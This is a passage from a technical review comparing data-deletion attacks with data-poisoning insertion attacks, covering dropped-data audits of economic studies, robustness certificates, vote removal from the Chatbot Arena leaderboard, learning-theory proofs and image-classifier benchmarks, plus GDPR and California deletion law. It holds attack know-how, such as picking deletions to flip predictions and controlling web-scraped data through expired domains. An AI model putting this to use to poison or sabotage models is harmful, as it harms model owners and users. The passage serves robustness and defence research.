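A direct test would take the forget sets chosen against each unlearning method and fully retrain the model several times without them and several times on the complete data. The difference in the attack's success rate between these two conditions would measure the harm from losing the data. Any further success when the approximate method removes the same sets would measure the harm from errors in its update.

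## Audits that look for the smallest set of records carrying a result

Economists and statisticians already remove carefully chosen records and retrain models, though not to study attacks. In a dropped-data audit, they search for the fewest records whose removal would reverse a finished analysis's conclusion, then refit the model without them. Because they retrain the model fully, any change comes from the missing data and not from a faulty update. Most of the audited models are linear regressions, which are much simpler than deep networks.

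### How an audit works

Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, asked how often economic findings depend on a few survey responses. Surveys always miss some people, and the people a policy later affects differ from those in the study, so a finding that depends on a few records may not hold for a slightly different population.

Trying every possible set would take far too long, so the audit relies on influence estimates:

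1. Fit the model to all the records and work out how large a change would reverse the conclusion.
2. Compute an influence score for each record.
3. Sort the records by score and add up the largest scores until the total reaches the required change.
4. Refit the model without those records.

If the conclusion reverses in the last step, it is fragile, even if the estimates in the earlier steps were rough. Broderick and colleagues looked for three kinds of reversal: the estimated effect changes sign, gains or loses statistical significance, or becomes significant in the opposite direction.

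### Microcredit, health insurance and cash transfers

Broderick and colleagues audited seven randomised trials of microcredit (small loans, mostly to poor households), each in a different country. They compared average business profits between households with greater access to loans and households without it. Sample sizes other than Mexico's are approximate.

| Country | Households | Effect on profit (standard error) | Removals that change the sign | Removals that give a significant opposite result |
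|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 16,561 | −4.5 (5.9) | 1 | 15 |
| India | 6,800 | 16.7 (11.8) | 6 | 32 |
| Morocco | 5,500 | 17.5 (11.4) | 11 | 30 |
| Ethiopia | 3,100 | 7.3 (7.9) | 1 | 66 |
| Bosnia | 1,200 | 37.5 (19.8) | 14 | 40 |
| Philippines | 1,100 | 66.6 (78.1) | 9 | 58 |
| Mongolia | 960 | −0.3 (0.2) | 16 | 38 |

Refits confirmed every reversal in the table. In the Mexico trial, the largest, removing one household moved the estimate from −4.55 to 0.40 dollars per fortnight. It also cut the standard error from 5.88 to 3.19, so this household accounted for about 70 percent of the estimate's variance. Its profits must have been extremely unusual.

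The sign changes are less dramatic than they look, because none of the seven original estimates was significant and the shift in Mexico was smaller than one standard error. Removing 15 Mexican households is more worrying, because the estimate becomes a significant benefit of 7.03 dollars, while the full data show no significant benefit.

Statistically significant results can be fragile too. In 2008, Oregon held a lottery among people who wanted to join Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. A study of the lottery reported better health on seven measures, most with p-values well below 0.01. For most of the measures, removing about 0.5 percent of the survey responses reversed the sign of the estimated effect. For one measure, the number of days without bad health, removing 10 of about 22,000 responses made the effect insignificant.

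Other findings held up better. A Mexican programme gave cash to poor households, and their consumption rose. The auditors had to remove 697 records, or 6.6 percent, to reverse the sign of this effect in the last period studied. The same study estimated that consumption also rose among ineligible neighbours, but removing three records made that effect statistically insignificant.

### Why more data need not help

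Broderick and colleagues trace fragility to a weak signal compared with the noise. The signal Δ is the change that would reverse the conclusion. The noise σ measures how much the records vary in their influence on the result, and dividing it by √n gives the usual standard error. The audit predicts that removing a share α of the records can reverse the conclusion if

$$\frac{\Delta}{\sigma} \le T_\alpha,$$

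where $T_\alpha$ depends on α and on how the influence scores are distributed. For α = 1 percent, $T_\alpha$ is 0.0266 if the scores follow a bell curve, and no distribution can push it above 0.0995.

This condition does not depend on the number of records. Suppose the signal is 0.02σ and the scores follow a bell curve. With 10,000 records, the estimate is two standard errors from zero and only just significant. With a million, it is 20 standard errors from zero, and nobody would doubt its sign. In both cases, removing the most influential 0.7 percent of the records reverses the sign, but that is about 70 records in the first case and about 7,000 in the second. An attacker with a fixed number of requests therefore gets weaker as the dataset grows, while one who can delete a fixed share of it does not.

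Azar, Feldman and Nadler (2025), in *Robustness of OLS to sample removals*, prove a similar result for ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a linear regression. They assume that the records are independent, that extreme values are rare and that no feature nearly duplicates a combination of the others. As the dataset grows, an adversary who chooses which records to delete can barely move the coefficients if the share deleted shrinks toward zero. If that share stays fixed, the adversary can still move them substantially.

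Azar and colleagues say that three or ten removals matter in some economic studies because the data break their assumptions. In the cash-transfer study, many of the records the audit removed had consumption 5 or 10 standard deviations above the average, and some had consumption more than 20 above it. In another study, of whether democracies report economic growth more accurately than dictatorships, the removed records came from only a few countries and years, so they were not independent.

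Broderick and colleagues had played down the role of outliers. Their simulated regressions could be fragile without any, and the cash-transfer study had already discarded consumption values above 10,000. The two accounts are compatible because a weak signal is enough to make a result fragile to the loss of a fixed share of the data, but a reversal after removing three of thousands of records usually requires a few records with extreme influence. Trimming at a fixed cut-off may leave many such records in the data.

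As a defence, a model's owner can limit the influence of extreme records. Azar and colleagues refitted the regressions with the Huber loss, which grows in proportion to large errors instead of to their squares. Reversing the sign of the cash-transfer effects then took roughly two to six times as many removals, and reversing the conclusion about growth reports took over 50 percent more.

### Certificates that no smaller set exists

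The final refit shows whether removing the records has the predicted effect. In a more complex model that pooled the seven microcredit trials, Broderick and colleagues picked 177 records, 0.5 percent of the data, whose removal was predicted to reduce a measure of variation between countries from about 0.10 to 0.02. Refitting the model without those records raised the measure to about 0.86.

A refit cannot show whether the search missed a smaller set. Masking can hide such a set, so Broderick and colleagues were too optimistic in arguing that their approximation would have found any small set capable of reversing a result. In *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2024) constructed a regression whose sign stays the same when any 158 records are removed. They then slightly altered one feature, which made the regression extremely fragile, but neither influence ranking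 nor greedy search found the small set of records whose removal would flip the sign.

To rule out such a set, an auditor needs a certificate, which is a proof that at least a certain number of removals are necessary. This is much harder to produce than an example of fragility. *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (Freund and Hopkins, 2023) found that standard optimisation methods work well for finding small sets in regressions with a few features, but that proving none exists remains difficult with three or more. *Provably Auditing Ordinary Least Squares in Low Dimensions* (2022) simplifies the problem by letting the auditor remove fractions of records. Removing whole records is a special case, so any minimum proved for fractional removals also holds for real deletions.

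Rubinstein and Hopkins made certificates practical for much larger regressions. They first rescale the features so that the curvature matrix of the full data is the identity. If $r_i$ is the residual of record i and $x_i$ its features, deleting a set F then changes the coefficients by exactly

$$\beta-\beta_{-F}=\sum_{i\in F} r_i x_i+\Sigma_{-F}^{-1}\Sigma_F\sum_{i\in F} r_i x_i.$$

Here $\Sigma_F$ is the deleted records' share of the curvature and $\Sigma_{-F}$ is what remains. The first sum is the ordinary influence estimate, and sorting the records gives its largest possible value for one coefficient. The second term contains the interactions that cause masking. The algorithm computes an upper bound on the size of each factor in this term over all sets of k records, then multiplies the bounds together. The resulting certificate is valid for any data, but it is often cautious because there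 may be no single set that reaches every bound. A second version handles categories such as country, where deleting every record in a category would otherwise make the bound infinite.

They applied it to 14 regressions from three published studies. The table shows six of them, each with the smallest set of records that earlier search methods had found could be removed to reverse the sign.

| Regression | Records | Smallest set found | Certified minimum |
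|---|---|---|---|
| Growth reports by type of government | 3,895 | 110 | 29 |
| Cash transfers, ineligible households, first period | 4,543 | 5 | 5 |
| Cash transfers, ineligible households, last period | 4,191 | 26 | 20 |
| Cash transfers, poor households, last period | 10,368 | 555 | 178 |
| Oregon, health not poor | 23,361 | 149 | 40 |
| Oregon, days without bad health | 21,881 | 72 | 21 |

Only one of the 14 certificates matches the size of the smallest known set, so the minimum for that regression is exactly five records. For growth reports, the minimum is between 29 and 110.

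These certificates hold against a deletion attacker who knows everything, and they do not require the owner to train the model differently, as certificates based on voting do. But each covers only one coefficient of a linear regression. Rubinstein and Hopkins leave logistic regression, a common choice for classification, to future work.

The fast search by Konrad and Kuschnig finds the most harmful set exactly, but it assumes that the adjustment for other variables stays fixed when records are removed. A full refit would update that adjustment, so a different set might do more harm. An exact audit is easy for a plain comparison of two averages, as in the microcredit trials. For any given number of removals from each group, the most harmful choice is to remove the highest profits from one group and the lowest from the other. With k removals in total, the auditor needs to try only k + 1 ways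 of dividing them between the groups.

### Votes behind a language-model leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks language models by popular vote. Users compare two models' answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. The site then fits a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model i a score $\theta_i$ and sets the probability that i beats j to

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)}}.$$

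In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) adapted Broderick and colleagues' audit to these scores. They looked for the fewest votes whose removal would change which model came first. For comparison, they removed a random 1 percent of the votes 100 times and counted how often the leader stayed the same. The Chatbot Arena votes they used date from the time of GPT-4, so the results are evidence about the ranking method and not about current models.

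| Data | Votes or games | Removals that change first place | Leader unchanged after random 1% removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 77% |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 49,938 | 9 | 100% |
| Webdev Arena (building websites) | 10,501 | 18 | 100% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 29,845 | 28 | 100% |
| Search Arena (answers using web search) | 24,469 | 61 | 100% |
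| MT-bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 | 100% |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 100% |

Removing two chosen votes from Chatbot Arena changed the top-ranked model from one version of GPT-4 to another, but removing about 575 random votes usually did not change the leader. In both chosen votes, a user had preferred a much lower-ranked model's answer to GPT-4's. Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.1 compare the same two pairs of answers, and it chose GPT-4's both times. Removing the votes may therefore have made the ranking more accurate, so a reversal in an audit does not always mean harm.

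The top two models also had almost equal scores. After the researchers removed every comparison involving the runner-up, changing the leader took 38 more removals. Without the models in second to fifth place, it took 63, still only about 0.1 percent of the original votes. Chatbot Arena publishes a more cautious ranking too, in which models share a place if their confidence intervals overlap. Changing the set of models in first place on that ranking took 29 removals.

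Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench was more robust because it uses expert voters and 80 carefully designed questions. It also compares only six models, so wider gaps between them could explain the result equally well.

It is hard to decide when a result's dependence on a small set of records should cause alarm. Every dataset has some set whose removal changes the result most, and that change will nearly always be larger than the change from removing a random set of the same size. *Testing Most Influential Sets* (2025) notes that existing methods measure how much a result changes but give little guidance on how to interpret the change. In one of its examples, the finding that rugged terrain holds back economic development in most of the world but not in Africa might depend on two small island nations.

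### The same question for a single prediction

In a linear regression, a prediction is a weighted sum of the coefficients. Rubinstein and Hopkins point out that the same audit can therefore look for the fewest records whose removal would push one prediction across a decision threshold, and certify a minimum number of removals. The available estimates for deep networks are not certified.

For each CIFAR-10 prediction it tested, *Datamodels* estimated the smallest set of training images whose removal would cause a misclassification. The estimated set had fewer than 100 images for over a quarter of the predictions and more than 250 for about half. Retraining without these sets caused the misclassification in most cases, but smaller sets may also be enough.

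Yang and colleagues could also have missed smaller sets of training texts, although one version of their search recalculates the influence estimates as it narrows the set.

The average set sizes these audits report are misleading because they leave out every prediction that the search failed to flip. The average for essay grades is 134 deletions, against 177 for tweet sentiment, but it covers only the most fragile ninth of the essays. The rest might need far more deletions, so the lower average doesn't show that essay grades are easier to flip.

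### From auditor to attacker

An auditor sees all the data and may remove any record, but an attacker can delete only records under its control. In the earlier example with 10,000 records and a signal of 0.02σ, the signal-to-noise condition gives a rough estimate that an auditor needs to remove about 70 records to reverse the sign. By the same approximation, an attacker who controls a random 1,000 of the records needs to delete about 120, and one who controls a random 500 cannot quite reverse the sign, even by deleting the best 250.

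The restriction matters much more when a result depends on one or two extreme records. An attacker would have to control the one household whose removal reverses the sign of the Mexican microcredit result to change it with a single request.

Seeing only part of the data limits an attacker less. In a regression with one coefficient, a record's influence is proportional to $x_i r_i$, so an attacker who knows the published slope can rank their own records without seeing anyone else's. They would need information about the other records to work out how many to delete.

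## Deletion compared with insertion

Suppose a model only reports the mean of its training data, which consist of 50 zeros and 50 ones. An attacker who has five ones deleted lowers the mean from 0.5 to 45/95, or 0.474. An attacker who inserts five zeros lowers it to 50/105, or 0.476. With ordinary values, the two attacks do almost the same harm. But an insertion attacker may be able to use values that no honest person would submit. Inserting five values of −1000 lowers the mean to about −47, whereas no set of deletions can lower it below 0, the smallest value in the data.

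Let m be the mean of n values. Deleting k points with value v and inserting k points with value u move the mean by

$$\frac{k(m-v)}{n-k} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{k(u-m)}{n+k}.$$

An inserted point u roughly cancels a real point v if u is as far from the mean as v but on the opposite side. An attacker who inserts points can choose u freely, while one who deletes points must choose v from the existing data.

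Deletion can do much more harm than insertion if inserted points must look like real ones. In the earlier ten-point slope example, deleting the two large points lowers the slope from 0.962 to 0. Inserting two points at (10, −10) also lowers it to 0. But if inserted points must stay within the range of the real data, the attacker's best choice is two points at (10, 0), which lower the slope only to 200/408, or 0.49.

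Deletion can also destroy information. If the mushroom app has only five pictures of a species, five deletions remove that species from the training set. An attacker who inserts data could add enough mislabelled copies to outweigh the five pictures, but the originals would still be there, and an owner who found the copies could remove them.

### Proofs in which removal does more harm

Ben-David, Bie and colleagues (2024), in *Distribution Learnability and Robustness*, prove that this difference can be decisive. Their learner estimates a whole probability distribution, such as how often people photograph each kind of mushroom, rather than predicting labels. Its error is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the estimated and true probability of any event. A class of distributions is learnable if, for any desired accuracy and confidence, some sample size is enough for every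 distribution in the class.

Let p be the true distribution and η the adversary's budget, as a share of probability. Under additive contamination, the learner's data come from

$$(1-\eta)\,p+\eta\,q,$$

where the adversary chooses q. Under subtractive contamination, the data come from a distribution p′ that is left after the adversary removes a share η of p and rescales the rest, so that

$$p=(1-\eta)\,p'+\eta\,q.$$

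A class is robust to contamination if, for some constant α, the learner's error is at most αη plus an arbitrarily small amount, given enough data. Ben-David and colleagues prove that every learnable class is robust to additive contamination, but some are not robust to subtractive contamination.

Their counterexample works like a library in which the learner receives random pages from one book. Most pages of every book are blank. Roughly 1/j carry text, spread evenly over a set of pages that differs from book to book, and a much smaller share, say 1/j², is a title page that identifies the book. With j = 100, 99 percent of the draws are blank, 0.99 percent are text and 0.01 percent are the title page. After 30,000 draws, the learner has a 95 percent chance of having received the title page, which determines the entire book.

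An adversary can remove the title page with a budget of only 0.01 percent. The learner must then infer which text pages the book contains from the ones it drew. Since the library has books of every finite length, any fixed number of draws is too small for some of them. The proof shows that the error is at least 0.0012, about 12 times the share removed. With j = 1,000, the error is about 125 times the share removed, and the ratio keeps growing with j, so no constant α is large enough.

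An adversary cannot do the same damage by inserting false title pages, because a false title page leads to a book whose text pages do not match the sample. The learner in the proof makes an estimate from every large subset of its sample, at least one of which contains no inserted pages, and keeps the estimate that best fits the whole sample. Its error relative to the true distribution is at most 2η plus an arbitrarily small amount. No one could run this procedure on real data, because a sample of 1,000 pages with 50 insertions has about $10^{85}$ subsets of 950 pages.

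Ben-David and colleagues also prove that any class that stays learnable when an adversary removes data stays learnable when the adversary both removes and adds data, so removal is the harder test. Classes that can be learned under strict differential privacy stay learnable under both kinds of contamination, but some classes that can be learned under the weaker form, which has a δ parameter, cannot be learned when the adversary removes data.

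The adversary in these proofs must choose its changes before the sample is drawn, whereas a real deletion attacker acts after the owner has collected the data. In *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025) let the adversary see the sample before making its changes. Removal still defeats the learner in this setting, and addition now does too. In the library example, the adversary can see which text pages the learner drew and add the title page of another book that also contains all of those pages. The learner then has two title pages and cannot tell which is false.

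Deletion keeps its advantage over insertion only if the adversary inserting data cannot see the rest of the dataset. That may be realistic, since adversaries usually insert data while the owner is still collecting it.

Blanc and Valiant (2026), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, prove that an owner can cancel the benefit an attacker gets from seeing the sample by collecting a larger sample and training on a random part of it. The size of the larger sample grows with the fourth power of the original size, so a method that needs 1,000 points could need a trillion or more under this guarantee. The required size does not depend on how many different values a data point can take when the attacker removes points, but it does when the attacker adds them, which is why the infinite library of Lechner and colleagues is not a counterexample.

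Blanc and Valiant also give a task in which seeing the sample helps an adversary who can only delete. A learner has to estimate how many of a million possible values a distribution can produce, given that those values are all equally likely. Ignoring logarithmic factors, about 1,000 draws are enough if the adversary cannot see them, but about a million are necessary if the adversary can. In a small sample, the main clue to the number of values is how often values repeat, and an adversary who sees the repeats can delete them.

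### Proofs in which addition is at least as strong

The ranking reverses when the learner only has to choose between two known distributions. Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, ask how many samples a tester needs to keep the combined probability of the two possible errors below one in ten. Write $n_{\text{sub}}(\varepsilon)$ for this number when the adversary can remove a share ε of the distribution, and $n_{\text{add}}(\varepsilon)$ when the adversary can add a share ε. For any small δ > 0, they prove that

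$$n_{\text{sub}}(\varepsilon)\;\lesssim\; n_{\text{add}}(\varepsilon)\;\lesssim\; n_{\text{sub}}((1+\delta)\,\varepsilon),$$

where ≲ means "at most a constant times". The constant may depend on δ but not on the two distributions. At equal budgets, removal is therefore never much stronger than addition, and an adversary who removes data can match one who adds data with a slightly larger budget.

Deletion and insertion can be nearly equivalent. Suppose a tester has 100 throws of a coin and wants to know whether it lands heads 50 or 55 percent of the time. Removing five tails from 50 heads and 50 tails leaves 50 heads in 95 throws, and so does removing five heads from 55 heads and 45 tails. Adding five heads to the first set of results, or five tails to the second, gives 55 heads in 105 throws. Either way, five changes make the coins indistinguishable. The theorem's budget for insertion is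 a share of the final data, however, so the five insertions use 4.8 percent and the five deletions use 5 percent.

Vallinayagam and colleagues show that even a tiny increase in the budget can sharply raise the number of samples a tester needs. For some pairs of distributions, an adversary who adds data can therefore force the tester to collect far more samples than one who removes the same share. These comparisons also hold, after another slight rescaling, for adversaries who see the sample before changing it.

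### Choosing which clean examples disappear

An adversary who replaces training points both removes clean data and inserts bad data. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, compare two such adversaries. Under malicious noise, examples become available for replacement at random, each with probability η. Under nasty noise, the adversary sees the whole sample and chooses which examples to replace, with about the same number in total. In both cases, the replacements can be anything. Any advantage the adversary gains under nasty noise therefore comes from choosing which clean examples to remove.

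That choice adds little when the learner has to cope with every possible distribution of inputs. If an efficient learner reaches error ε under malicious noise, then an efficient learner exists that reaches an error of about

$$\varepsilon(1-\eta)+\eta$$

under nasty noise at the same rate. This can still be a noticeable loss. With η = 5 percent, the best error that a deterministic classifier can guarantee is about 5.3 percent under malicious noise and 10 percent under nasty noise. But a problem that is efficiently learnable with one kind of noise does not become hopeless with the other.

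On a single fixed distribution, nasty noise can do much more harm than malicious noise. Blanc and colleagues prove that for any number r, there is a learning problem that an efficient learner can solve under malicious noise at some rate η, but for which no efficient learner gets even 51 percent of labels right under nasty noise at rate η/r. The proof assumes, as most of cryptography does, that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. It combines labels that look random to anyone without a secret key with codes that can recover a message after some of its symbols are lost, so a small part of the data can make the rest understandable.

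Many learners avoid this large gap. Blanc and colleagues consider learners whose output stays the same if someone adds an input twice with opposite labels. Against such a learner, an adversary can cancel a clean example by inserting the same input with the wrong label, so one insertion has the same effect as one deletion. Replacing an example then takes two insertions, one to cancel the clean example and one to add the bad one. This fits their theorem that these learners can withstand nasty noise at almost half the rate at which they can withstand malicious noise. The voting certificate for the mushroom app described earlier has a similar ratio, covering 11 deletions but only five altered pictures.

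Both adversaries replace the examples they remove, which a deletion attacker cannot do, so none of this proves that deletion alone can do unlimited harm.

### Why these proofs do not contradict one another

The proofs reach different answers because they give the learner different tasks.

| Proof | The learner's task | Limit on computation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben-David and colleagues | Estimate an unknown distribution | None | Removal can defeat a learner that survives addition |
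| Lechner and colleagues | The same, against an adversary who sees the sample | None | Removal and addition can both defeat it |
| Vallinayagam and colleagues | Choose between two known distributions | None | Addition is at least as strong, and the two nearly match |
| Blanc and colleagues | Predict labels | Must be efficient | Choosing what to replace can matter without limit on one fixed distribution |

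In the library, a tester who knows the contents of two particular books can still tell them apart after the title pages are removed, by waiting for a text page that appears in only one of them. Removing the title pages makes identification hard when there are infinitely many candidates, but Vallinayagam and colleagues' tester has only two.

The gap that Blanc and colleagues find comes from limited computing power, not missing information. With unlimited time, a learner could try every function in its class and keep the one that agrees with the most examples. For any class of labelling functions that is learnable without noise, this gives an error proportional to η under both malicious and nasty noise. More computation would not help in the library case, because the learner there lacks data.

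The result of Ben-David and colleagues does not apply directly to image classifiers, because image classifiers predict labels. Ben-David and colleagues note that, for label prediction, any hypothesis class learnable from clean data is also learnable from corrupted data. Their proof is better seen as an extreme case of erasing a small class of data than as a forecast for neural networks.

### Deletion against an insertion benchmark

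Only Barash and colleagues have directly compared a deletion attack with an insertion benchmark for neural networks. In the CIFAR-10 test described earlier, their attack had an average success rate of 0.145 on two of the networks, MobileNetV2 and VGG11. The benchmark figure for the same two networks was 0.085. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) reported that figure after testing several published attacks under common rules.

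The comparison is less equal than it looks.

| | Deletion test | Insertion benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Attacker's budget | Up to 50 deletions | 25 altered images |
| Restriction on the attacker | None on which images to delete | Each pixel may change by at most 3 percent of the brightness range, and labels stay the same |
| Attacker's substitute network | GoogLeNet | ResNet-18 |
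| What counts as success | Any wrong label | One particular wrong label |
| Average success rate | 0.145 | 0.085 |

The deletion attacker had up to twice the budget and an easier goal, since any of nine wrong labels would do. The benchmark attack alters 25 images that would otherwise be in the training set, so it isn't a pure insertion attack, and the alterations have to be almost invisible. An attacker who could add images with any label might submit 25 mislabelled copies of the target, and would probably succeed far more often.

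The difference of six percentage points could also be partly chance. Schwarzschild and colleagues ran 100 trials per test. If Barash and colleagues ran 50 per network, as they did on MNIST, the difference is about one and a half standard errors. That is weak evidence that deletion did better, even under these unequal rules. They also chose the CIFAR-10 targets at random, so some of the successes may be ordinary mistakes by a model trained on only 2,500 photographs.

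Knowing the model made far more difference to an attack's success than the choice between deletion and insertion. The benchmark has no figure comparable to the success rate of 0.25 that Barash and colleagues reported on ResNet-18, because attackers in the benchmark were given that network. This result impressed Barash and colleagues most, and they believed ResNet-18 had been the hardest network to attack in the benchmark. According to the results that Schwarzschild and colleagues published with their code, Bullseye Polytope, the attack that produced the 0.085, succeeded 85 percent of the time when the attacker knew the network.

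The benchmark also includes networks trained from scratch on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, with 500 of them altered. The best attack, Witches' Brew, succeeded in 45 percent of attempts on ResNet-18, 25 percent on MobileNetV2 and 8 percent on VGG11. In *Datamodels*, 250 deletions were enough to change the prediction for about half of the test images, so chosen deletions may be at least as effective as nearly invisible alterations at changing a single prediction. This is only a rough comparison, because *Datamodels* counted any wrong label as a success, and its forget sets took a lot of computation to find.

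Two experiments are not comparable just because they use the same percentage of the data. Schwarzschild and colleagues altered 1 percent of the images in training sets of different sizes, and the attacks' success rates rose or fell with no consistent pattern. Small changes to the setup also mattered. For example, mirroring the target image cut one attack's success rate from 92 to 7 percent. Deleting a target's neighbours might be less sensitive to such changes because it empties the whole region around the target, but no one has tested this.

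### Adding points and replacing them

The closest comparison for overall accuracy is an experiment in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023). The attack starts from parameters that would make the model perform badly. It then crafts points whose gradients cancel those of the clean data at those parameters, so that training converges to them.

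Lu and colleagues attacked three MNIST models with crafted points equal to about 3 percent of the training set. In one version they only added the points, and in the other they first removed a similar number of clean points at random. The last two columns show tests where the added points' pixel values were restricted to the range found in real images. In the final column, the owner also used Sever, a filter that removes points with unusual gradients.

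| Model | Accuracy before | Drop, points added | Drop, points replaced | Drop, realistic pixel values | Drop, realistic values and filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.35% | 22.97 | 23.10 | 11.28 | 9.66 |
| Fully connected network | 98.04% | 6.10 | 6.35 | 3.25 | 2.26 |
| Convolutional network | 99.13% | 9.55 | 9.62 | 5.87 | 4.36 |

Replacing points lowered accuracy by at most a quarter of a percentage point more than adding them did. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) cites this experiment when it describes replacement as "notably easier" than addition, but the figures do not support that. The experiment also does not measure how much a chosen deletion would add to the harm, because the removed points were random, and losing a random 3 percent of MNIST hardly matters. Lu and colleagues suggest removing the most important points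 instead, but they did not try it.

The more informative restriction, to realistic pixel values, cut the damage by 39 to 51 percent. Much of the attack's strength therefore came from values that no real image contains, like the −1000 in the mean example, and a deletion attacker cannot add such values.

Extreme values do not work equally well on every model. Lu and colleagues prove that any positive share of added points can move a least-squares regression to any parameters the attacker wants, as long as the points can lie far enough out. In logistic regression, the pull of each added point towards a chosen set of parameters w is limited. If t measures how confidently those parameters give the point its assigned label, its contribution to the balance of gradients along w is

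$$\frac{-t}{1+e^{t}} \ge -0.28.$$

Moving an added point further out eventually weakens its pull, because the model already fits it. If the clean data pull away from the target model w with strength c > 0, the attacker has to add at least c/0.28 times as many points as the training set contains. For the target model in one MNIST test, this threshold was 115 percent of the training set. An attacker who only wants to do damage needs far fewer points. Adding points equal to 10 percent of the training set lowered the accuracy of logistic regression by 64 percentage points.

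On CIFAR-10, Lu and colleagues' attack lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-18 by 13.7 points by adding 3 percent more training data. When Li and colleagues deleted the 2 percent of images with the highest or the lowest loss and retrained, accuracy fell by about half a point. Li and colleagues were not looking for the most harmful deletions, and Lu and colleagues' attack may have used unrealistic pixel values. But the difference is so large that insertion is very probably the stronger way to lower overall accuracy.

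### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to compare the best deletion attacks with the best insertion attacks on the same model, with the same budget and goal.

*Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication* (2025) studies an attacker who can delete or duplicate real data points. Duplication is a very limited form of insertion, because it cannot introduce new values. In a simulated regression, the attack barely changed the fitted line when the data lay close to it, but had much more effect when the data were noisy. Noisy data contain more outliers, and deleting or duplicating an outlier can shift the line. The test combined deletion and duplication, so it does not show which did more harm.

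Other studies compare chosen deletions only with random ones. Cianfarani and Cohen built requesters that use Shapley values to pick points, which clearly outperformed random requests on image classifiers. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Locally Differentially Private Triangle Counting Protocols* (2026) studies attacks on a count rather than a trained model. People report their contacts with random noise added, and an analyst estimates how many groups of three all know one another. Deleting the reported contacts whose removal lowered the estimate most did more damage than deleting contacts at random.

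A fair experiment would retrain the same model after each attack, with the same targets and the same k. It would also need three kinds of insertion attacker: one who may only duplicate real points, one who may alter them slightly, and one who may add anything. Deletion might well beat duplication but lose to unrestricted insertion, as in the slope example, and an experiment with only one kind of insertion attacker could not show this.

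### Access, filters and the attacker's ceiling

An insertion attacker must get data into the dataset before training, which can be cheap when the data is collected from the web. *SAGE* (2026) cites work by Carlini and colleagues showing that someone could have controlled 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images, by buying expired web domains that the dataset still linked to. A deletion attacker instead needs the right to withdraw real data points.

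A deletion attacker has the advantage of studying the finished model before making a request, while someone who plants data has to guess how the model will behave. If the owner processes requests in rounds, the deletion attacker can also adjust each request to the latest update, an ability that Cianfarani and Cohen call adaptivity.

Inserted points stay in the training set, where the owner can look for them. Clean-label attacks, which keep the labels correct and alter the inputs, are harder to spot than wrong labels, though Schwarzschild and colleagues found that some supposedly clean images were visibly distorted. Data filters cannot find points that have been deleted, but Barash and colleagues concede that an owner who knows the size of the dataset may notice that some are missing. An owner who handles deletion requests knows exactly which points were removed, but not whether the requests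 were meant to do harm. Deletion is also harder to reverse, because an owner who finds every inserted point can restore the original training set, while no filter can bring back deleted data.

The points a deletion attacker controls also limit how much harm the attacker can do. In the survey of contacts, a person with five contacts belongs to at most ten groups of three, so leaving out those contacts can lower the count by at most ten, while inventing contacts could raise it by much more.

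For a model that the owner retrains, the ceiling has an exact form. Let O be everyone else's data and C the attacker's own contribution. After the attacker deletes F, the owner trains on

$$(O\cup C)\setminus F = O\cup(C\setminus F).$$

Deleting F leaves the same training set as if the attacker had contributed only the points in C∖F from the start. In the mean example, suppose the attacker supplied ten of the 100 values, five ones and five zeros. Deleting the ones gives a mean of 45/95. Inserting five zeros into the other 90 values also gives 45/95. A single contributor's deletion attack therefore has the same result as an insertion attack with genuine points, except that the attacker chooses which points to keep after contributing them. If the attacker withdraws everything, the model is only as bad as if the attacker had never joined.

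The proofs about removal assume an adversary that can delete other people's data, so the harm it can do is not limited in the same way. An ordinary requester can delete an important record only if they supplied it.

Jasiorski and colleagues consider attackers who can add points to the training set before requesting deletions, which increases the maximum harm the deletions can do. The malicious member of the mushroom app could contribute hundreds of excellent pictures of rare species, and the owner might then stop collecting such pictures elsewhere. Withdrawing them all would leave the app worse than if the member had never joined, even though every picture was genuine.

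## Deletion outside the laboratory

Most of the experiments assume that the attacker can withdraw any record in a large pool and that the owner then updates the model, but current law guarantees neither.

### What people may have deleted

In the European Union, the right to erasure comes from Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It covers personal data (information about an identifiable person), not everything a person has contributed. A mushroom picture linked to a member's account may be personal data, but it probably no longer is once the owner has permanently removed the link.

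The requester also needs a legal ground. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the national privacy regulators, lists six in *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026). For example, the person may have withdrawn consent, or the organisation may no longer need the data. There are also five exceptions, one of which covers scientific research and statistics if erasure would make the work impossible or seriously impair it. The more a deletion would damage a research model, the stronger the owner's case for refusing it.

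California's general privacy law lets residents ask a business to delete personal information that it collected from them. The state's Delete Act covers data brokers, which trade in information that people never gave them directly. A single request on the state's deletion platform reaches every broker that holds information about the person, according to *Delete Request and Opt-Out Platform (DROP)*, a page by the state's privacy regulator, CalPrivacy. Since August 1, 2026, brokers have had to collect new requests at least every 45 days. They don't have to delete information that the government makes public, according to JD Supra's *California’s Deletion Request and Opt-Out Platform (DROP) is Live*. The platform is poorly suited to an attack on a model, because the attacker can't choose which of a person's records a request covers.

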